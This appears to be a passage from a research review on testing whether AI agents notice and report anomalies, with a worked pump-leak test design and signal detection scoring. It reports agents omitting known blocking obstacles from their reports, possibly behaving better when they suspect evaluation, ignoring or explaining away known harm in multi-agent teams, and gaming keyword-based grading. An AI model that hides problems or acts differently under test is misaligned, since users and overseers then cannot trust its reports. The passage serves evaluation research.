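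One family uses a file that lists the members of the S&P 500 share index on each date. All of a date's symbols are in a single cell, separated by commas. An agent that extracted only the first symbol from each cell would produce, without crashing, a normal-looking table that tracked one company instead of the whole index. The user might not discover the mistake for weeks.

DiscRun-Bench scores the data and the warnings separately, so an agent that produces correct data without mentioning the data's limitations gets a different result from one that gives the right warnings but the wrong numbers. In its usual scaffold, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 57 percent of the problems that the prompt had not named. It mentioned 76 percent of the problems that the task required it to report, most of which the prompt had hinted at.

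Averages like these hide large differences between problems. Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned a unit conversion in 37 of their 38 combined runs, but when the format of the data did not match its documentation, they mentioned this in only one of 37. A test made up mostly of unit errors would make both models look very diligent.

Chen and Arifuzzaman then put Haiku in a scaffold with four phases. The model first reads the task and writes a short plan covering the goals, the likely input files and the topics the answer should address. It then does the work, checks the submitted answer, and either corrects it or refers it to a person. Haiku's overall rate of stating the relevant caveats rose from 74 to 90 percent, slightly above Sonnet's 85 percent in the ordinary scaffold. For problems the prompt had not named, Haiku's rate rose from 57 to 74 percent.

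Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that many silent failures happen because no step in an agent's routine prompts it to consider problems, and not only because the agent cannot find them. Their evidence supports this. They credit planning with a little over half of the improvement in the overall task score, and later checking and correction with only about 6 percent. They did not break down the rise in the caveat rate in the same way, so their evidence doesn't show how much of that rise came from planning.

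Some of that rise may come from the new scaffold accepting more answers rather than from better noticing. In 15 percent of its ordinary runs, Haiku wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting, and the scaffold rejected it. The new scaffold accepted such answers. Chen and Arifuzzaman could not tell from the stored outputs how many caveats had been lost in the rejected answers.

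The scoring also relies on keyword matches, so an agent can get credit for using the right words without understanding the problem. GPT-4o mini once repeated the documentation's vocabulary in its explanation but did not apply the policy in its code. Since the caveat rates do not count warnings about problems that were absent, an agent could raise its rate by listing every caveat it could think of. The new scaffold did not help GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which often failed to complete the tasks.

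In its May 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.8, which Chen and Arifuzzaman cite, Anthropic promoted the model as more likely to flag things it is unsure about. This fits the model's unusual behaviour in Shin's tests and suggests that training can also make a model more forthcoming.

### Obstacles that agents leave out

However, newer models are not always more likely to report problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that, in two tests, the two new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. On most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as the older one.

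These omissions are harder to excuse than those in the nodule cases. A missing file affects the work the user asked for, and a user who doesn't know about it may trust a result based on incomplete data. The agent had also run into the obstacle directly. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' safety documentation, OpenAI describes the obstacles as "known", so the failure was in reporting them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) apparently covers one of the two tests in a section called "Blocker Deception". The name suggests that the agent misleads its user, but an agent could also leave out an obstacle because it had found a way around it and no longer considered it important.

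Models may behave differently in tests than at work. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated than its predecessor did, and Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading as models get better at this. If a model reports obstacles more carefully when it suspects a test, the measured rate of omission will be too low.

### Teams in which nobody checks

An agent working in a team can also leave a problem for someone else to deal with. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write a program that used intensive care patients' records to decide whom to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the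 agents had to choose between missing cases and spending more.

The teams' programs generally missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share they caught was 59 percentage points lower. The difference was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Each programmer was responsible for one part of the system. The teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients. When an agent did discover this, the team was less likely to try to fix it. Some agents treated the problem as someone else's job, explained it away or ignored it.

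The researchers used a regression to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours explained. Across the five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams' programs. This advantage shrank to 18 points after accounting for whether anyone had tested the whole program, and to 17 after also accounting for whether anyone had discovered the harm. It fell to 4 points when the regression also included whether anyone had tried to fix the harm. Failing to act on a known problem therefore seems to have mattered more than failing to find one.

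That estimate depends partly on the order in which the researchers added the behaviours. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which identified the behaviours from transcripts, had been told how well each program performed. It had to quote evidence for each behaviour, but knowing the result may still have influenced what it looked for. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the others. The same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap in that task only for Opus 4.7.

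Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Shin's reviewer succeeded, but it had the full case and a single job, to find what the report had left out. The team's reviewers were checking separate parts of a program, and a part can work as specified while the whole program misses sick patients.

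Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. Naming one of them safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better, though results were uneven for two of the five models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification that the project manager shared with everyone.

The specification seems to have worked differently from the safety lead. On its own, it raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 15 percentage points, but the teams did not test their programs or discover harm any more often. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the agents' decisions more cautious. The agents' programs probably required less evidence before treating a patient, which would catch more sepsis without making them any better at telling who had it.

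## How can expert cues be turned into a test for AI agents?

Most of the agent tests described so far used problems that researchers invented, such as a planted solution file. To find out whether agents catch what experienced people catch, researchers would have to start from the experts' own cues. That takes seven steps, most of which have some precedent, but nobody appears to have published a test for AI agents that includes all seven.

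| Step | Precedent |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect incidents | Standard practice in cognitive task analysis |
| 2. Extract the cues | Standard practice in cognitive task analysis |
| 3. Check which cues separate fresh experts from novices | Done in policing, medicine and power supply, but not to build a test for AI |
| 4. Confirm that each cue reaches the agent | Done for faults in software; a proposal for expert cues |
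| 5. Write the cases and their variants | Done in part for text, images and program code; the full set is a proposal |
| 6. Pilot the cases on people | Done for tests of human skill; a proposal here |
| 7. Run the agent | Standard practice |

### The pump incident and its cues

In an invented example, a small pump called P-2 delivers 100 litres of cooling water a minute, and the seal around its shaft starts to leak. A controller keeps the flow steady by opening a valve, so the flow reading never changes. Over five days, the valve goes from 46 to 52 percent open. Water from the leak gets into a bearing, whose temperature rises from 58 to 66°C, still below the alarm threshold of 80°C. An operator should walk past the pump every night and record the visit in the shift log, but last night's entry is missing.

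The missing log entry is a cue for an experienced operator, even though it is not a symptom, because the leak did not cause it. The gap suggests that nobody has been next to the pump, where anyone would have seen the puddle.

An interviewer would use the critical decision method to get these details from the operator who caught the leak. The plant's records for the same days are just as important, because the operator may remember only that the valve "was creeping up" and a test case needs the actual readings. Before the case is built, a pump engineer should also check that a leak of this size would move the valve by six points.

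### Which cues separate experts from novices?

An interview may produce a dozen signs, some of which any trainee would notice. Morrison, Wiggins and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring relative cue strength as a means of validating an inventory*, developed a way to sort them. They studied offender profilers, who infer what an unknown criminal is like from the details of a crime. They first interviewed experts and novices to collect the concepts each group used. They then timed how quickly people recognised a connection between pairs of these concepts, and finally surveyed people on how they perceived the concepts. The timed task distinguished experts from novices.

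Morrison's *Profiling the profiler* (2010), the doctoral thesis behind this work, reports that the experts recognised some connections quickly and consistently, and that their survey ratings matched their response times. The novices gave the connections similar ratings. When Morrison taught novices the experts' connections, they made better decisions in one profiling task but not in a task designed to be closer to real work. A list of valid cues may therefore capture only part of what an expert does with them.

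For the pump, researchers could show pairs such as "steady flow" and "valve opening" to trainees and to experienced operators who had not been interviewed. If only the experienced operators connected a pair quickly, recognising it would probably depend on experience. Both groups would presumably connect a hot bearing with a failing one. That cue could stay in the case, but an agent catching it would be little evidence of expert-level noticing.

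Experts may connect two signs quickly and still be mistaken, so researchers should check the maintenance records to see whether valves at the plant creep open before seals fail.

The check also depends on finding real experts. In *Identifying Diagnostic Experts* (2012), Loveday, Wiggins and colleagues used a method similar to the first half of the procedure. They interviewed two children's intensive care practitioners whom peers had recommended, turned the interviews into scenarios, piloted these, and gave the finished tasks to 50 other staff. Years of experience correlated only weakly with performance (0.33 at most, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

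Loveday and colleagues sorted the staff into 26 "genuine experts" and 24 "experienced non-experts". The evidence for these groups is partly circular, because the researchers used the same scores to form the groups and to compare them. Loveday, Wiggins and colleagues (2013) provide better support in *An objective approach to identifying diagnostic expertise among power system controllers*. They studied 65 controllers and found three groups that also differed in how well they diagnosed problems. Researchers building an AI test could likewise choose their experts by measured performance, though this takes more work than asking a manager for names.

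### Getting each cue to the agent

An agent can use the valve's movement only if a tool returns the valve's history. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a set of tests for agents in industrial maintenance, already includes tools that return an asset's sensor values over a chosen period, along with thousands of work orders. The missing log entry takes more care to set up, because the agent must be able to read the whole log and learn that a visit was due. It cannot notice a gap in a log it sees only as search results.

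Researchers could check the cues the way Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked software faults in *When Agentic Executions Fail*. They ran five applications built from AI agents, injected ten kinds of fault, such as a slow tool or a corrupted response, and asked language models to diagnose the fault from the logs. A script compared each of the 250 faulty runs with a fault-free run of the same input to confirm that the expected sign had appeared. When it had not, they repaired the injection instead of dropping the case, because dropping such cases would have left a set that was too easy.

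Even so, one sign remained unreliable. With a 15-second delay injected into messages between agents, the delayed step ran anywhere from 3 seconds faster than normal to 26 seconds slower, because the work inside it took a varying amount of time. Similarly, a pump's ordinary variation could hide a small leak.

A sign can also be present but meaningless to a reader who lacks the right background. In one fault, a safety check let through a request it should have blocked, and the log recorded an ordinary "pass". Each of the five models, four small Qwen models and the much larger DeepSeek-v4-pro, listed this fault among its top three guesses in at most one of 25 cases. To recognise it, they would have needed to know that the request broke the rules.

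The pump case depends on similar local knowledge, such as where the valve normally sits and how often operators visit. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) describes tasks built around private conventions, which let researchers separate agents that lack a piece of knowledge from agents that cannot apply it. Researchers could make the same distinction in the pump case by running it with and without a page of site notes. The notes should be short, because in one of Chen and Arifuzzaman's data tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded with the data alone but ran out of steps when it also had the documentation.

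After each run, the researchers should check which data the agent retrieved. According to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), many failures on one industrial benchmark came from data access rather than reasoning. For example, agents invented equipment identifiers and miscounted events. If an agent missed a leak because it looked up the wrong pump, the error reveals little about its ability to notice leaks.

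### The harmless twin

Every faulty case needs a harmless version with the same readings and an innocent explanation. For the pump, a maintenance note could list the reasons for the readings. The strainer after the valve is clogging, so the note would warn that the valve will keep opening until someone cleans the strainer on Friday. It would also explain that the bearings are running warm because the ventilation fan is off for repair during a hot week, and that the nightly visits are suspended until the fan is back.

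The two versions differ by a single character in the note, which is about P-2 in the harmless version and P-3, a pump in another room, in the faulty one. A note about P-3 doesn't explain P-2's readings. An agent that reports P-2 in both versions has reacted to the readings without using the note, and an agent that stays silent in both may have accepted the note without checking which pump it was about.

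Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) introduced the general method for language models in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They asked the experts who had built a test to make small changes to its items that would usually change the correct answer. One item paired two photographs with the claim that two chow dogs were facing each other in one of them. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats" made the claim false. Across ten tests, models did much worse on the altered items. The researchers warn that such items can reveal a weakness but cannot prove that a model has none, because nobody can write every possible variation.

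Without twins, an agent that constantly raises the alarm can look skilled. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested models on pairs containing a program function with a security flaw and the same function after a programmer had fixed it. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 score of the seven models they accessed through commercial interfaces, but it flagged both versions in 82 percent of 1,000 pairs and got both right in only 11 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged both in 53 percent and got both right in 18 percent.

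Some of those errors may come from wrong labels in the test. About half of the pairs took their labels from bug-fix records, and earlier research that Cichoń and Dmitruk cite found that 20 to 71 percent of the labels in such datasets were inaccurate. A twin for the pump could also be mislabeled. A clogged strainer doesn't rule out a leak, so a careful operator might still send someone to look. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance whether a false alarm includes suggesting that someone check the pump, or only saying that it is failing.

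### Four strengths, and one cue removed at a time

Researchers could vary the size of the leak to find out how strong the signs must be before an agent reports them. In the invented plant, the valve normally fluctuates by about two points and the bearing temperature by about three degrees.

| Strength | Valve opening over five days | Bearing temperature over five days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 to 48% | 58 to 60°C |
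| 2 (the original incident) | 46 to 52% | 58 to 66°C |
| 3 | 46 to 60% | 58 to 72°C |
| 4 | 46 to 72% | 58 to 78°C |

No version sets off the alarm. At strength 1, the readings stay within their usual variation, so even an expert might reasonably say nothing. Each strength needs its own matching harmless case, since an agent may report large changes in the readings whether or not the note explains them.

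*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) is a loose precedent. It tests agents for false memories using misleading questions of five strengths, and the stronger ones include phrases that draw the agent's attention. The pump case should not include such phrases, because if the log described the valve as "unusually far open", the case would test how the agent responds to emphasis. A stronger version of the case should change only the readings, as a larger leak would.

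Removing one cue at a time shows whether an agent's report depends on that cue. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used a comparable method to study what drives the behaviour of language models. An investigator changed one detail of a prompt and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether the model misstated the function's range. The study counted a change as influential if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not influential if by 15 or less.

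Removing a cue from the pump case is harder than renaming a parameter, because the readings depend on one another. If the researchers hold the valve reading at 46 percent while the leak grows, the flow should fall, and an agent that knows this might report a faulty sensor. They could leave out the valve data, but then the agent might report the gap. Restoring the log entry also adds information, since a completed visit with no remarks suggests there was no puddle. A pump engineer should check each version for side effects.

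Since one cue can stand in for another, researchers would also have to remove cues in pairs, or present each one alone.

### Three instructions

The agent's routine task is to fill in a weekly report on P-2 with its average flow, running hours and stoppages. To do this, it must open the table of sensor readings and the shift log, so the signs are available whether or not it looks for them. One group of runs uses this request alone, a second adds "report anything unusual", and in a third the user asks directly whether anything is wrong with P-2. Each run starts afresh so that the agent cannot carry over hints from earlier runs.

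| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Leak and harmless twin | Whether the agent takes the explanation into account |
| Strengths 1 to 4 | How large the signs must be before the agent reports them |
| All cues and one cue removed | Whether the report depends on that cue |
| Routine task, with and without "report anything unusual" | The effect of inviting the agent to report problems |
| "Report anything unusual" and the direct question | The effect of pointing the agent to the pump |

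The last two comparisons are easy to overinterpret. Inviting reports may make an agent look more carefully, or may only make it more likely to mention what it had already found. The agent learns from the direct question where to look and can infer that someone is worried, so researchers should ask the same question about the harmless twin. An agent that still misses the leak when asked directly either cannot recognise it or did not retrieve the data.

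Testing four strengths, each with a leak and a twin, under three instructions would take 24 versions. Removing the three cues one at a time at strength 2, again under three instructions, would add nine. Ten attempts at each version would mean 330 runs, all about one leaking seal. These runs would describe an agent's response to that incident in detail but would be weak evidence about other faults. Shin's 64 written cases had a similar limitation, because they contained only eight dangerous findings. With a limited budget, using more incidents and fewer versions of each would be better.

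### Piloting on people, then running the agent

Before running an agent, researchers should give the cases to people who do not know where the problem is. Expert review alone is not enough, because a reviewer who knows about a trap can judge whether it is realistic, but not whether a colleague would notice it unprompted. For *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), for example, a consultant with more than 15 years' experience vetted the traps hidden in 70 research tasks.

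The people in the pilot should receive the same data and instructions as the agent. If experienced operators miss the leak even at strength 4, the original operator may have relied on something missing from the records, such as a sound. If the experienced operators report the twin as often as the leak, the note isn't a convincing explanation. Trainees should do worse than the experienced operators on at least some versions, or the test isn't measuring expertise.

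An operator can't judge the same incident twice, because they would remember the answer. With eight incidents, each in eight versions (four strengths, with and without a fault), an operator could see every incident once, in a different version each time. Forty operators would give 40 judgements of each version across all eight incidents, but only five of each version of a single incident, such as the pump case. Larger numbers are possible if companies cooperate. *Evaluating situation assessment* reports results on a cue-based test from 320 electricity network operators at 11 companies.

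The agent then takes the same cases. The researchers should record the model, date, scaffold and tools, keep the log of every run, and allow the agent enough tokens (roughly, word fragments) to finish its answer. When Cichoń and Dmitruk limited answers to 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19 percent of its attempts. The researchers should not count an unfinished answer as a decision that the pump was fine.

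### How case writing can spoil the test

Test writers who know the answer tend to make it too easy to find. The leak is almost obvious in a table that contains only the valve position and the bearing temperature. Writers can avoid this by placing the cues among the plant's other readings, then checking that neither trainees nor a simple threshold program can find most of the faults. The added readings make the record longer. In Zhang and colleagues' software test, the median full log was about 108,000 tokens and the longest about 638,000, too long for most of the models they used. Shortening the record makes the test cheaper to run but may reveal which parts matter.

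Wording can also give the answer away. Gardner and colleagues mention a well-known language test in which the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appeared with one of the possible answers, so a model could rule that answer out without understanding the sentence. Small edits reduce this problem but may not remove it. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, a program that looked only at word frequencies ranked the flawed function above the fixed one 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, even when both functions were the same length. Researchers could run a similar program on their own cases and rewrite the ones it solves, but training it would probably take far more cases than a small set of incidents would provide. Using one note for both versions of the pump case is an easier precaution.

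A model's training data may already include a famous accident and its cause. Changing the names and numbers helps, but the sequence of events may still be recognisable. Unpublished incidents are safer, though a company may refuse to share them or require that they stay private, which prevents other researchers from checking the test. Shin avoided copying known cases by combining parts from templates. This takes little effort, but the same findings keep recurring, and for a pump it could produce combinations of readings that no real pump would show.

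Interviewing only the operator who caught the leak creates a different bias, because someone who worries about every valve will sometimes be right. Asking about wrong suspicions and missed cases too, as Militello did with nurses, is a partial remedy, and the wrong suspicions can supply realistic harmless twins. A stronger remedy is to select seal failures from the maintenance records and interview whoever was on duty each time, but this would take many more interviews. People who noticed nothing may also have little to say, and some may be reluctant to discuss a miss.

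Hindsight also affects the labels. Someone who knows that the seal failed on day 6 may feel that the valve was clearly suspicious on day 2. The researchers should therefore separately label when the leak began and when an expert could reasonably have suspected it. The first date comes from the simulator or from inspecting the broken seal. For the second, they could show the record one day at a time to experts who do not know how it ends, mix in harmless records, and note when each expert first wants to investigate. Each expert can judge a given record blind only once. The experts will probably disagree about the day, and the spread of their answers is more informative than a single date chosen by the test's writer.

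Gardner and colleagues advise against trying out cases on a model while writing them, because writers start to collect that particular model's failures, which adds another bias. They estimate that one person could write about 1,000 altered items in roughly a week for many language tests. Cases like the pump would take far longer, since each needs a consistent set of readings and several experts' time.

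### Does the agent have to use the human cues?

An agent might catch the leak without using any of the operator's cues, for example by noticing that the pump's motor was drawing slightly more power or by comparing P-2 with years of data from similar pumps. If the alarm is correct and early, the plant benefits just as much. Requiring the agent to mention the valve would penalise it for finding better evidence. The operator's cues partly reflect human limits, since an operator cannot compare thousands of readings at once.

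An agent can still raise a correct alarm for a bad reason. If it reports P-2 because it mistakes 66°C for a reading above the alarm limit, it is right about this pump but would also raise false alarms about healthy ones. *Beyond True or False* (2026), a study of how language models explain security flaws, counts a correct warning as a miss if the model gives the wrong reason. The study also tests models on repaired versions of the code, where it does not count a different, legitimate concern as a false alarm. Fewer than 30 percent of the responses contained correct reasoning about both versions of the same code.

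A reasonable rule for the pump would accept any reading that the leak affects, whether or not the operator used it. The agent would have to identify P-2 and cite at least one such reading, but it would not have to say "seal leak", because that is diagnosis. An expert would need to assess each unexpected reason, which is slower than matching keywords. For example, if the agent cites the motor's power, the expert has to work out whether a leak would change it.

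The agent's explanation may also be wrong about why it raised the alarm, as people's explanations often are. *Would this change your answer?* treats such explanations as claims to test. If the agent says that the valve alerted it, but reports the leak just as often without the valve data, it didn't need that data. It may have relied on the bearing temperature, or on an accidental difference in how the simulator generated the faulty data. Giving the leak and its twin identical readings guards against the second possibility, because both would then contain that difference.

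## How should an agent's sensitivity to anomalies be scored?

The pump test measures the share of leaks that the agent reports (its hit rate) and the share of harmless twins that it reports (its false-alarm rate). Researchers can use signal detection theory to convert these rates into separate measures of the agent's sensitivity and its response criterion.

### Signal detection theory

Engineers developed signal detection theory to assess how well radio receivers picked out faint signals from noise, and psychologists later applied it to people. It assumes that every case gives the observer some evidence that something is wrong, and that the observer reports an anomaly when this evidence reaches a criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of a psychologist who diagnoses an attention disorder in any child who scores 10 or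 higher on a checklist, where the score is the evidence and 10 is the criterion. Some healthy children will score 10 or higher and some children with the disorder will score lower, so moving the criterion reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other.

Researchers usually cannot observe an agent's evidence directly, but they can work out where its criterion lies from how often it reports leaks and twins. Suppose agent A reports 60 percent of leaks and 10 percent of twins, and the evidence from each follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation. The criterion is then 1.282 standard deviations above the twins' average, because 10 percent of twins exceed it, and 0.253 below the leaks' average, because 60 percent of leaks exceed it. The agent's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, which is 1.535 standard deviations.

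In the general formulas, z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is 0.253 and z(0.1) is −1.282:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

An agent with a d′ of 0 cannot tell leaks from twins. The value c measures how far the criterion lies from the midpoint between the two averages. It is positive for an agent that needs a lot of evidence before it reports and negative for one that reports readily. Both formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide (the equal-variance assumption).

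### Two agents with the same d′

Agent B flags 90 percent of anomalies but also 40 percent of normal cases. The last three rows of the table show what would happen if each agent checked 100,000 cases, 100 of which were anomalous.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 40% |
| d′ | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| c | +0.51 | −0.51 |
| Anomalies caught | 60 | 90 |
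| False alarms | 9,990 | 39,960 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.6% | 0.2% |

B is no better than A at telling anomalies from normal cases, even though its hit rate is much higher. Its users would have to check about 445 alarms to find each real anomaly, compared with about 168 for A. Accuracy doesn't reveal this difference either, since both agents would score 75 percent on a test in which half the cases were anomalous.

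Anomalies are so rare that nearly all of even A's alarms are false, as with recalls from breast screening. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes the same problem in collision warnings for drivers.

Real models can differ in the way A and B do. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models on a test of whether to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but they need opposite corrections, because Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. In other experiments, Dong and colleagues shifted models' criteria without significantly changing their sensitivity, so an agent with a good d′ and a badly placed criterion may be fairly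 easy to fix.

### What mistakes cost

The better agent for a plant depends on how much a miss costs relative to a false alarm. In every 1,000 cases, B catches 0.3 more anomalies than A and raises about 300 more false alarms, so B is better only if a miss costs more than about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. A is better than an agent that never reports anything only if a miss costs more than about 167 times as much as a false alarm.

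The best criterion follows from the costs and the prevalence, p. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys, gives a formula that amounts to this:

best c = ln{[(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a needless alarm / cost of a miss]} / d′

Each cost is the difference in value between the mistake and the correct response. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a needless alarm and one case in 1,000 is anomalous, the best c for an agent with A's sensitivity is about +1.5. The agent would catch only 23 percent of anomalies, but it would flag only 1.2 percent of normal cases and would be slightly better than no agent. A and B would both be worse than no agent if they kept their actual criteria.

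Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, show that the criterion that earns the most points may not be the most accurate one. One of their simulations penalized false alarms more heavily than misses. The highest-scoring criterion there was right 82 percent of the time, although another criterion could have been right 84 percent of the time.

These costs are hard to estimate, so researchers should show how the ranking of agents changes across a plausible range of values. They also depend on what the agent recommends. Having an operator look at P-2 on the next round takes a few minutes, while shutting the pump down could stop production.

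### When the equal-variance assumption fails

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the assumption of equal spread on three small language models answering factual questions. The test used the probability a model assigned to its own answer as evidence for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The assumption failed for all three models. The ratio of the two curves' spreads should have been 1, but it was as low as 0.52.

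Recognising a correct answer is a different task from detecting a leak, but a similar imbalance would change the comparison between A and B. If the twins' curve were 0.6 times as wide as the leaks' curve, and A relaxed its criterion until it flagged 40 percent of twins, it would catch about 81 percent of leaks. B catches 90 percent at that false-alarm rate, so B would be more sensitive even though the formula gives both agents the same d′.

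Researchers can't check whether the assumption holds from yes-or-no answers, but they can from ratings, as Stanislaw and Todorov explain. An agent could rate its concern about each case from 1 to 6. Researchers would first count only a 6 as a report, then a 5 or 6, and so on, which gives five pairs of hit and false-alarm rates. The area under the curve plotted from these pairs is the chance that a randomly chosen leak gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen twin. This area doesn't depend on where the agent sets its criterion.

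Asking for a rating also tells the agent to look for trouble, which would spoil the routine-task version of the pump test. In that version, graders could instead rate the strength of any warning the agent gives. *Represented but misread* (2026) tried to shift models' criteria by stating that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the texts they were judging came from an AI. Telling an agent how common anomalies are would likewise prompt it to look for them.

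### Detection rate against cue strength

A single d′ also doesn't show how strong the signs have to be for the agent to notice them. For the pump, researchers can calculate d′ at each of the four leak strengths. The results below are invented.

| Strength | Leaks reported | Twins reported | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 35% | 10% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 15% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 95% | 60% | 1.4 |

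The agent's hit rate is highest at strength 4, but this doesn't show that it does best there, because it also reports most of the twins at that strength. It has apparently begun to react to the size of the readings and disregard the maintenance note that explains them.

Dong and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to results of this kind. They asked models whether using a particular tool was wise, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and scored each case by how much the tool would help or harm. The curve has the form

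P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − τ)))

where x is the score, a is how steeply the curve rises, and τ is the score at which the model says yes half the time. They use a as the measure of sensitivity and τ as the measure of the criterion. However, the models' answers looked more like a step. The models said yes much more often once a tool no longer made matters worse, but hardly any more often as its benefit grew. In nine of the 21 models with a well-determined criterion, the share of yes answers never reached half, so τ was an extrapolation. Researchers should therefore publish the rate at each strength along with any fitted curve.

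### Time gained

An early warning is worth more than a late one, provided it leaves enough time to act. In Greenstein and Rouse's *A Model of Human Event Detection in Multiple Process Monitoring Situations*, eight people watched displays of nine simulated processes for faults that became more obvious over time. They earned more points for catching a fault early and lost a fixed number for each false alarm.

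For the pump, researchers could give the agent one more day of records at a time and note when it first reports the leak. The lead time is the gap between that report and the alarm or failure. Averaging it only over the faults an agent catches can be misleading. Suppose agent X catches three of ten faults, each five days before failure. Agent Y catches the same three just as early and five more with one day's notice. The average lead time is 5 days for X and 2.5 for Y, although Y is plainly better. Counting each miss as zero days gives 1.5 for X and 2 for Y. A graph of the share of faults caught by each day before failure would also show Y's advantage, while keeping the misses visible.

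Daily checks also give the agent more chances to raise a false alarm. An agent that flags a healthy pump on 10 percent of days would flag 41 percent of healthy pumps at least once in five days, if its errors on different days were independent. Researchers should therefore compare lead times between agents that raise about the same number of false alarms per pump per week.

### Where the agent failed

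The log of each run can help evaluators identify the stage of noticing where an agent failed. In this invented example, the agent attempts 100 leak cases.

| Stage | Evidence in the log | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Available | A tool returned the valve's history | 90 |
| Perceived | The reasoning mentions the valve's movement | 55 |
| Judged significant | The reasoning treats the movement as odd | 35 |
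| Investigated | The agent looked for an explanation | 30 |
| Reported | The answer tells the user about it | 20 |

The discovery@k measure from the solution-injection experiments covers only the first row. The largest drop is between the first and second rows, but it is also the least certain, because reasoning traces are incomplete. The 15 runs in which the agent called the movement odd and then didn't tell the user are much clearer failures, and changing its instructions might prevent them.

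### Grading written reports

Agents usually answer in prose, so the scoring rules have to define which sentences count as reporting the anomaly. Besides naming P-2 and citing a reading that the leak affects, the agent should have to say that the reading may need attention. Graders could treat some typical answers as follows.

| What the agent writes | Grade |
|---|---|
| P-2's valve has opened six points at a steady flow, so someone should check it | Names the anomaly |
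| P-2 may need attention | Vague: the right pump but no sign |
| Operators should inspect all equipment regularly | Generic: no credit |
| P-2's valve has opened six points, which is normal | A miss, but the agent perceived the sign |
| P-2's bearing is above its alarm limit | The right pump for a false reason: recorded separately |

Vague warnings are less of a problem if graders apply the same rule to leaks and twins without knowing which is which. If an agent writes "P-2 may need attention" in 80 percent of each, its d′ for those warnings is 0, even if the graders accept every one. Researchers can calculate d′ with and without vague warnings to see whether counting them changes the result.

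Long lists of warnings need an extra check, because the twins expose only needless warnings about P-2. An agent could mention the leak along with 19 warnings about other machines, and its user might never get to the one that mattered. Graders should count the separate warnings in each report, and an expert should judge how many were worth reading. If the agent ranks its warnings, researchers can also score the first one alone, then the first three, then the whole list.

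Some anomalies are a matter of degree. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, use the example of air traffic control. The rules they cite define a conflict as two aircraft within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, but a controller may treat 8 miles as urgent in busy traffic and be unconcerned by 6 miles in level flight. They propose giving both the event and the response a value between 0 and 1. If experts rate a leak as 0.6 of an anomaly and a grader rates the agent's warning at 0.3, the case counts as 0.3 of a hit and 0.3 of a miss. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off for weak leaks, but someone still has to choose the scale, and that choice may affect the results.

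### Checking model judges against experts

Keyword matching is easy to run but unreliable. A person checked 1,200 of the automatic gradings in Cacioli's study and found that the program had rejected 30.1 percent of the correct answers, mostly because its list of accepted answers was incomplete or the models' answers were wordy. Shin found that keyword matching erred in the other direction, counting more reports of dangerous findings than language-model judges did.

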